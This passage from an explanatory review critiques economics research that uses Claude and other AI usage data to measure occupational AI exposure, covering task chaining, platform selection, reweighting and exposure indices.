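Suppose checking a draft takes 10 minutes and AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Drafting alone then takes 10 ÷ 0.9, or 11.1 minutes. Adding the analysis to the same chain brings the total to 10 ÷ 0.81, or 12.3 minutes, so the extra step adds only 1.2 minutes. If the data scientist could do the analysis by hand in 5 minutes, that would be faster than using AI for that step alone, which would need its own check, but slower than adding the step to the chain. Whether AI is used for a task therefore depends on the tasks next to it.

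To test this, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tasks people do with AI. They labeled each O*NET task with usable Claude data as automated or augmented, whichever made up the larger share of its conversations, and coded all other tasks as manual. Of 17,925 pairs of occupations and tasks, 9.1% were augmented, 4.0% automated and 86.9% manual. In the main tests they merged the augmented and automated labels into "AI-executed", because in their model an automated step feeds directly into another AI step, whereas Anthropic's label doesn't depend on what comes next.

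O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's full task list in the most reasonable order. Ten alternative prompts led to the same conclusions. The researchers also used a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners recorded 13,482 steps in order. The catalogue has no Claude data, so they gave each step the label of the O*NET task closest in meaning. Only 4% of the steps were labeled AI-executed.

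| Prediction | O*NET occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-executed tasks occur in runs | Average run of 1.45 tasks, longer than in randomly shuffled data | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in shuffled data |
| AI is more likely for a task if a neighboring task uses it | 11 percentage points more likely per immediate neighbor; 4 to 6 with controls | Not tested |
| AI use is lower where exposed tasks are scattered | −0.01 to −0.09 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero | −0.26 to −0.35 standard deviations, statistically significant |

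An average run of 1 would mean that no two AI-executed tasks were adjacent, so 1.45 indicates modest clustering. The neighbor effect is more substantial, given that only 13% of all O*NET tasks are AI-executed. Some of the controlled estimates compare similar tasks in different occupations. Tasks two places away had almost no effect once the researchers added controls, as the model predicts if chains are short.

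For the third prediction, Demirer and colleagues measured how scattered the exposed tasks were:

*fragmentation = (all tasks − exposed tasks + blocks of consecutive exposed tasks) ÷ all tasks*

A job with ten tasks, four of them exposed, has a fragmentation score of (10 − 4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7 if the four are all together and (10 − 4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 1 if no two are adjacent. The regression holds the share of exposed tasks constant, so it compares jobs by how those tasks are arranged. The coefficients in the table show how AI use changes when fragmentation rises by one standard deviation.

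The researchers suggest they found an effect only in the business processes because people had recorded the order of the steps there. That is plausible, but those processes have weaker AI labels. Adjacent steps with similar wording may also match the same O*NET task and share its label, which would create runs of matching labels without any chaining. The evidence is stronger for the second prediction than for the third.

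None of the tests measures a chain directly. Anthropic assigns each conversation to a single task, so two adjacent AI-executed tasks may come from different people at different companies. When the researchers looked only at tasks labeled automated, the neighbor effects were smaller and often insignificant.

### Is a missing task done by hand?

The 86.9% figure is too high an estimate of manual work. The Anthropic file used in the study linked Claude conversations to 3,364 task statements. For 1,066 of them, the collaboration pattern of every conversation was either withheld or unclassified. Demirer and colleagues coded these tasks as manual even though people had used Claude for all of them. Counting them as AI-executed would have raised the AI-executed share from 13% to about 19%, assuming they matched O*NET occupations at the same rate as the other tasks.

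Changes in O*NET's wording probably hide more AI use. Of the 2,298 statements with a usable label, 468 did not match the 2023 version of O*NET that the researchers used. If one of these tasks appears in that version in different words, it counts as manual. Tasks also count as manual if they fell below Anthropic's minimum number of conversations or if people do them with another company's model.

Some labels also overstate automation. One task labeled automated is communicating traffic and crossing rules to students and adults, which is part of a crossing guard's job. Crossing guards still do this work themselves, but a teacher who asks Claude for a road safety handout could produce that label.

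Demirer and colleagues argue that missing tasks mainly make real patterns harder to detect, so the true effects may be larger. This would hold if the gaps were random, but neighboring tasks are often similar, so they may meet or miss Anthropic's minimum together and create runs unrelated to chaining. Shuffling the order also separates similar tasks, so it does not rule this out. Comparing similar tasks across occupations is a better safeguard, and the neighbor effect there is still 4 to 5 percentage points. The study gives reasonable evidence that AI use clusters within jobs, but its figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how much work people still do without AI.

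### Countries and states

The Stanford, task-chaining and Apollo studies all use the Index's task or occupation figures, not its country and state tables. To study places, researchers can instead combine occupation scores with data on where people in each occupation work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, used this approach to identify the places and groups most exposed to AI and those most likely to adapt to job losses. Johnston and Makridis (2025) used a similar approach to study industries within each US state, based on theoretical exposure. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Johnston and Makridis found that employment had risen in the more exposed industries.

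These methods predict exposure from the kinds of jobs in a place, whereas Anthropic's tables record actual Claude use there. Two states with the same mix of occupations would get the same predicted exposure even if people in one used Claude twice as much. Researchers could use the state tables to check how often such differences occur, but the tables are less suited to measuring effects on jobs. There are only 50 states, and those that use Claude most may also differ in income, education and industry, all of which affect employment directly.

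## Can use of one company's models stand for AI use across the workforce?

Economists who join the Index to employment records assume that Claude use for an occupation's tasks reflects AI use by the people in that occupation. This assumption may be wrong for three reasons. Claude's users have a different mix of jobs from the workforce. People also use Claude for tasks that belong to occupations other than their own. And Anthropic cannot see the work people do with other companies' AI. The resulting difference between the people and tasks on one AI service and those in the workforce is called platform selection.

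### Who uses Claude, and for whose tasks?

The usage tables don't include users' jobs, but Anthropic asked users about their jobs in a survey for its June 2026 report. It approached a random sample of Claude users and linked each of about 9,700 respondents to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions. Computing workers made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents and 7% of US jobs, but management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions.

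Managers are overrepresented among the respondents but underrepresented in the task data. Anthropic suggests that they use Claude for tasks other than management. Lighter use by managers could explain part of the gap, but it would explain all of it only if the average manager had about one-seventh as many sessions as everyone else.

The survey also has a selection problem, because people chose whether to answer and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. Women made up only 12% of the linked respondents, and their automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after Anthropic accounted for occupation. If women made up half of users and that difference held, the overall automation share would be almost 3 percentage points lower (0.38 × 7.3 ≈ 2.8), and correcting for occupation alone would not account for this.

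ChatGPT data show the same mismatch between tasks and jobs. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) cites a study by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher (2026) in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations matched the task of editing written materials, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list that task. The most common 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of AI use in chat data but only 19% when workers reported their own tasks.

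In a survey in August and November 2024, 73% of people who used AI at work used ChatGPT, 46% used Gemini and 12% used Claude. Respondents could name several products, and the shares have probably changed a lot since. Claude's small share would bias the data only if people used different services for different kinds of work, for example if programmers favored Claude and lawyers favored a specialist legal product.

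### Comparing Claude use with employment

Yin and Ogut measure platform selection with a simple ratio:

*platform ratio = occupation's share of conversations ÷ occupation's share of employment*

A ratio of 1 means an occupation's share of Claude use equals its share of jobs. The usage shares below come from the March 2026 release, and the employment shares are for May 2024.

| Occupation group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude.ai use | Ratio | Share of API use | Ratio |
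|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Yin and Ogut interpret the ratio as a measure of who uses the platform. But Anthropic sorts conversations by task, so an occupation's ratio also includes people from other occupations who do its tasks. The conclusion reverses for managers, whose ratio is 0.6 when based on conversations but about 3.3 when based on survey respondents (23% ÷ 7%).

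The ratio also reflects real differences in AI use. In the 2024 survey, 55% of computing workers had used AI at work, compared with 10% of food preparation workers, so a complete record of workers' AI use would probably still give computing a ratio above 1. But the share of workers using AI differs only about sixfold between the two groups, while their Claude.ai ratios differ 120-fold. Heavier use per person and a greater tendency to choose Claude over other AI tools could both contribute to the remaining gap.

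In Yin and Ogut's model, the ratio distorts exposure scores as follows:

*measured exposure = platform ratio × true exposure + bias in which tasks appear + random error*

True exposure here is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. If it is 0.4 for two occupations with ratios of 2 and 0.5, their measured scores would be 0.8 and 0.2, ignoring the other terms. Dividing each score by the occupation's ratio gives 0.4 for both. Yin and Ogut call this correction workforce reweighting.

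### How much do the results depend on the data source?

Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis with ten versions of an exposure score to see whether platform selection affects research findings. Three were versions of Anthropic's observed exposure, three used shares of Claude.ai conversations, two used shares of API requests and two came from Microsoft Copilot. The employment data came from the American Community Survey, an annual household survey by the US Census Bureau, for 2015 to 2024. They contained 13.1 million person-years (one record per person per survey year).

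The analysis compares how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. Each figure below is the percentage-point change in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. The last two rows come from a separate test in which Yin and Ogut rebuilt the observed exposure score using only one channel.

| Exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
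|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Microsoft Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |
| Claude.ai share, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai share, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| API share, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Observed exposure rebuilt from Claude.ai, February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.069 |
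| Observed exposure rebuilt from the API, February 2026 | +0.055 | +0.025 |

Yin and Ogut report that the estimated employment decline is 1.9 times as large with the latest Claude.ai sample as with the first (0.222 ÷ 0.116). This comparison leaves out the reweighted scores. A statistical test did not quite rule out that all ten scores have the same underlying relationship with employment, but it did rule this out for wages and labor force participation.

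Their second finding is that estimates based on Claude.ai and API data have opposite signs, but the evidence for a real reversal is weak. The signs differed in all three releases with both channels, but only when Yin and Ogut used the rebuilt observed exposure scores. When they used plain shares of API requests, the estimates were negative, like those for Claude.ai. None of the positive API estimates was statistically significant. The two channels also covered different sets of occupations, and for February 2026 the API analysis had 4.5 million person-years while the Claude.ai analysis had 5.8 million. Both February estimates are positive when 2020 and 2021 are excluded.

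Third, reweighting shrinks the observed exposure estimate by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, and the Copilot estimate by 42%. Yin and Ogut expected the Copilot estimate to shrink less because Copilot's scores track the distribution of jobs more closely. But without 2020 and 2021, the observed exposure estimate is close to zero even before reweighting. A likely reason is the pandemic, when unemployment rose much more among the least exposed workers, who more often work in person. If the "before" period includes those years, the recovery of in-person jobs looks like a relative decline in exposed ones.

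A related check tests whether exposed and unexposed occupations were already following different trends before 2022. Yin and Ogut give three conflicting results for it. In one passage none of seven scores failed the check, in another six of ten did, and in the appendix six of seven did. These problems make the estimates a poor guide to AI's effect on employment.

They do less to weaken the paper's main argument, that exposure scores from different data are not interchangeable. Excluding the pandemic years, the estimates from the first and latest Claude.ai samples are −0.017 and −0.162, an even wider gap. Yin and Ogut also found that 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking between those two samples. Researchers who use the Index should therefore check their results with more than one release and, where possible, more than one company's data.

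### Does reweighting fix the problem?

Dividing an occupation's observed exposure score by its platform ratio can overcorrect for platform selection. Computer programmers score 0.75, and dividing by computing's average ratio of 9.5 would leave them with 0.08, which would imply that AI is barely relevant to programming. Reweighting this way assumes that an occupation's score rises in proportion to its share of conversations, but extra conversations do not raise a task's score once it has passed the minimum of 100 observations. Platform selection still affects which tasks pass, since tasks from overrepresented occupations reach the minimum more easily.

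The correction also favors large occupations. Yin and Ogut's reweighted ranking puts customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers as the most exposed. When they apply the correction to plain conversation shares, the result is each occupation's share of employment, which contains no information about AI. They report that customer service representatives rise 145 places, but Anthropic's published observed exposure scores already rank that occupation second, so they must have started from a different ranking.

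Reweighting is also limited because it corrects the mix of occupations in the data but not the mix of tasks within each occupation. If lawyers use Claude mainly for drafting, legal drafting will still be overrepresented compared with negotiation and court appearances. Correcting this would require matching the platform data to a representative survey of how workers divide their time among O*NET tasks.

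Yin and Ogut present the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. The true effect lies between them only if selection across occupations and selection within them bias the estimate in the same direction, which current data cannot test. This assumption is plausible if, in both cases, people adopt AI first where it helps most. It could fail if, for example, law firms do their most automatable work in specialist software, because Claude's data would then underrepresent the tasks where AI matters most to lawyers.

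Yin and Ogut argue that only the users can explain the difference between Claude.ai and the API, because both channels use the same models and classification method. But the channels also differ in how the work is done. People type into Claude.ai themselves, while API requests come from software. A company that automates customer service may send thousands of requests without any customer service representative using Claude.

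The same example shows why chat data are a poor measure of job losses. A representative who loses the job to such a system stops appearing in chat data as a worker, while the automated requests may appear in the API data. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better at measuring how AI helps its current users than how it replaces workers. This seems right for Claude.ai but less clearly so for the API.

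### The link with projected job growth

Anthropic tested observed exposure against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10-percentage-point increase in observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower over the decade. Anthropic called the relationship slight but took it as some validation of the measure, especially because theoretical exposure alone showed no relationship with projected growth.

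Yin and Ogut also stated the result per standard deviation of exposure. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 0.70 points less growth, and reweighting reduced this by 45%, to 0.38 points. Both estimates are statistically significant but imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.35 to 1.05 and 0.04 to 0.72. The reduction also depends on the same questionable division by the platform ratio.

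They then replaced observed exposure with other measures. Copilot scores were associated with 1.50 points less projected growth and ChatGPT use with 1.74 points more. The ChatGPT result is crude because the public data divide workers into only five groups, so every occupation in a group gets the same value. The share of workers who report using AI at work is a more useful comparison, and it was associated with 1.67 points more growth. This does not show that Anthropic's result is wrong, because the number of workers who use AI is different from how much of their job it covers. But "more AI use" can predict either faster or slower growth, depending on how researchers measure it. Because the growth figures are projections, none of these results shows what AI has done to jobs.

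### Building Claude use into another index

Researchers can also carry platform selection into new measures by fitting them to Claude data. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) presents two versions of an exposure index built at MIT. Seven AI models rated 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, using the same basic test as Eloundou and colleagues. The models also received news and research passages and information about working conditions. One version of the index weights the seven models equally. For the other, calibrated version, the researchers chose weights that bring the combined ratings as close as possible to Anthropic's task penetration scores.

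Only 7.6% of the matched tasks had a penetration score above zero. People may still use AI for the tasks that scored zero, as they may for those that Demirer and colleagues coded as manual. Because most scores were zero, the calibration gave more weight to models that gave low ratings. Qwen3, which gave the lowest ratings on average, received 51% of the weight.

Mouchel and colleagues tried to limit this by giving a zero less weight when the seven models rated the task as highly exposed. They acknowledge that this approach is circular, since the calibration then partly relies on the ratings it is supposed to correct.

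Checking Eloundou and colleagues' feasibility ratings against task penetration is also circular. Anthropic's formula filters out every task they rated as not feasible, so none of those tasks can have a positive score.

Mouchel and colleagues showed how much this inflates the older ratings' scores. They measured how often each index ranked a task with positive penetration above one with zero penetration, where guessing would give 50%. Across all the test tasks, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues scored 77%. Among the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, their ratings scored only 54%, while the versions of the MIT index scored 64% to 67%.

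The filter excludes little Claude use, because tasks rated as not feasible accounted for only 3% of use in Anthropic's data. A larger concern is that the ratings date from 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin, Vu and Persico that repeated the rating exercise with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. Updating the filter could therefore change observed exposure even if people's use of Claude did not change, and the result would depend on which model rated the tasks.

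Calibrating to Claude use also changes which workers count as exposed:

| Index | Average exposure, lowest-paid fifth of workers | Average exposure, highest-paid fifth | Workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.177 | 0.498 | 36.2 million |
| MIT, equal weights | 0.127 | 0.493 | 39.0 million |
| MIT, calibrated to Claude | 0.086 | 0.418 | 30.1 million |

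Calibration lowers exposure by about a third for the lowest-paid workers but by only 15% for the highest-paid. The ratio of the highest-paid workers' exposure to that of the lowest-paid therefore rises from 3.9 to 4.9, although the absolute gap narrows slightly. A retraining program that used the calibrated index would direct a larger share of its help to well-paid workers.

Low-paid jobs often involve physical work, so lower scores for them could be more accurate. But on a test that used no Anthropic data, the calibrated version of the index was slightly worse at separating physical from non-physical tasks, even though its occupation scores matched observed exposure a little better. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the equal-weight version for describing what AI can do, and it seems the better choice for most policy uses too.

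### Data from other AI companies

Microsoft's data are the closest alternative for studying detailed occupations. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) analyzed about 200,000 US conversations with the consumer version of Copilot from January to September 2024. Outsiders can download scores for occupations and work activities, but not the conversations.

Microsoft's method avoids some of the problems with matching each conversation to a single O*NET task. It matches a conversation to every relevant activity on a list of 332 that apply across occupations, and it separates what the user wants from what the AI does. If someone asks how to repair a printer, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the AI's is explaining how. Microsoft also treats all activities above a minimum share of use equally, to reduce the influence of who happens to use Copilot. Its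 scores correlated only weakly with wages (0.13). But the data are now two years old and cover a single free product.

OpenAI's public ChatGPT data are much less detailed than the Index. According to Yin and Ogut, the data give figures only for broad occupational groups, so researchers cannot use them to compare, say, programmers with database administrators. Google's AI & Economy ATLAS links Gemini use to O*NET, as the Index does for Claude. Of these companies' datasets, Anthropic's is the most useful for tracking detailed tasks over time because it has repeated releases and separate figures for chat and the API.

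Yin and Ogut show mathematically that combining several companies' data could reduce platform selection if each service overrepresented different occupations. The benefit is limited because the services overlap in the occupations they overrepresent. Across the 22 major occupational groups, Claude's usage shares correlate at 0.43 to 0.79 with the Copilot, ChatGPT and worker survey measures, while none of the platform measures correlates above 0.33 with employment. An average would still give too much weight to work that is common on all of these services.
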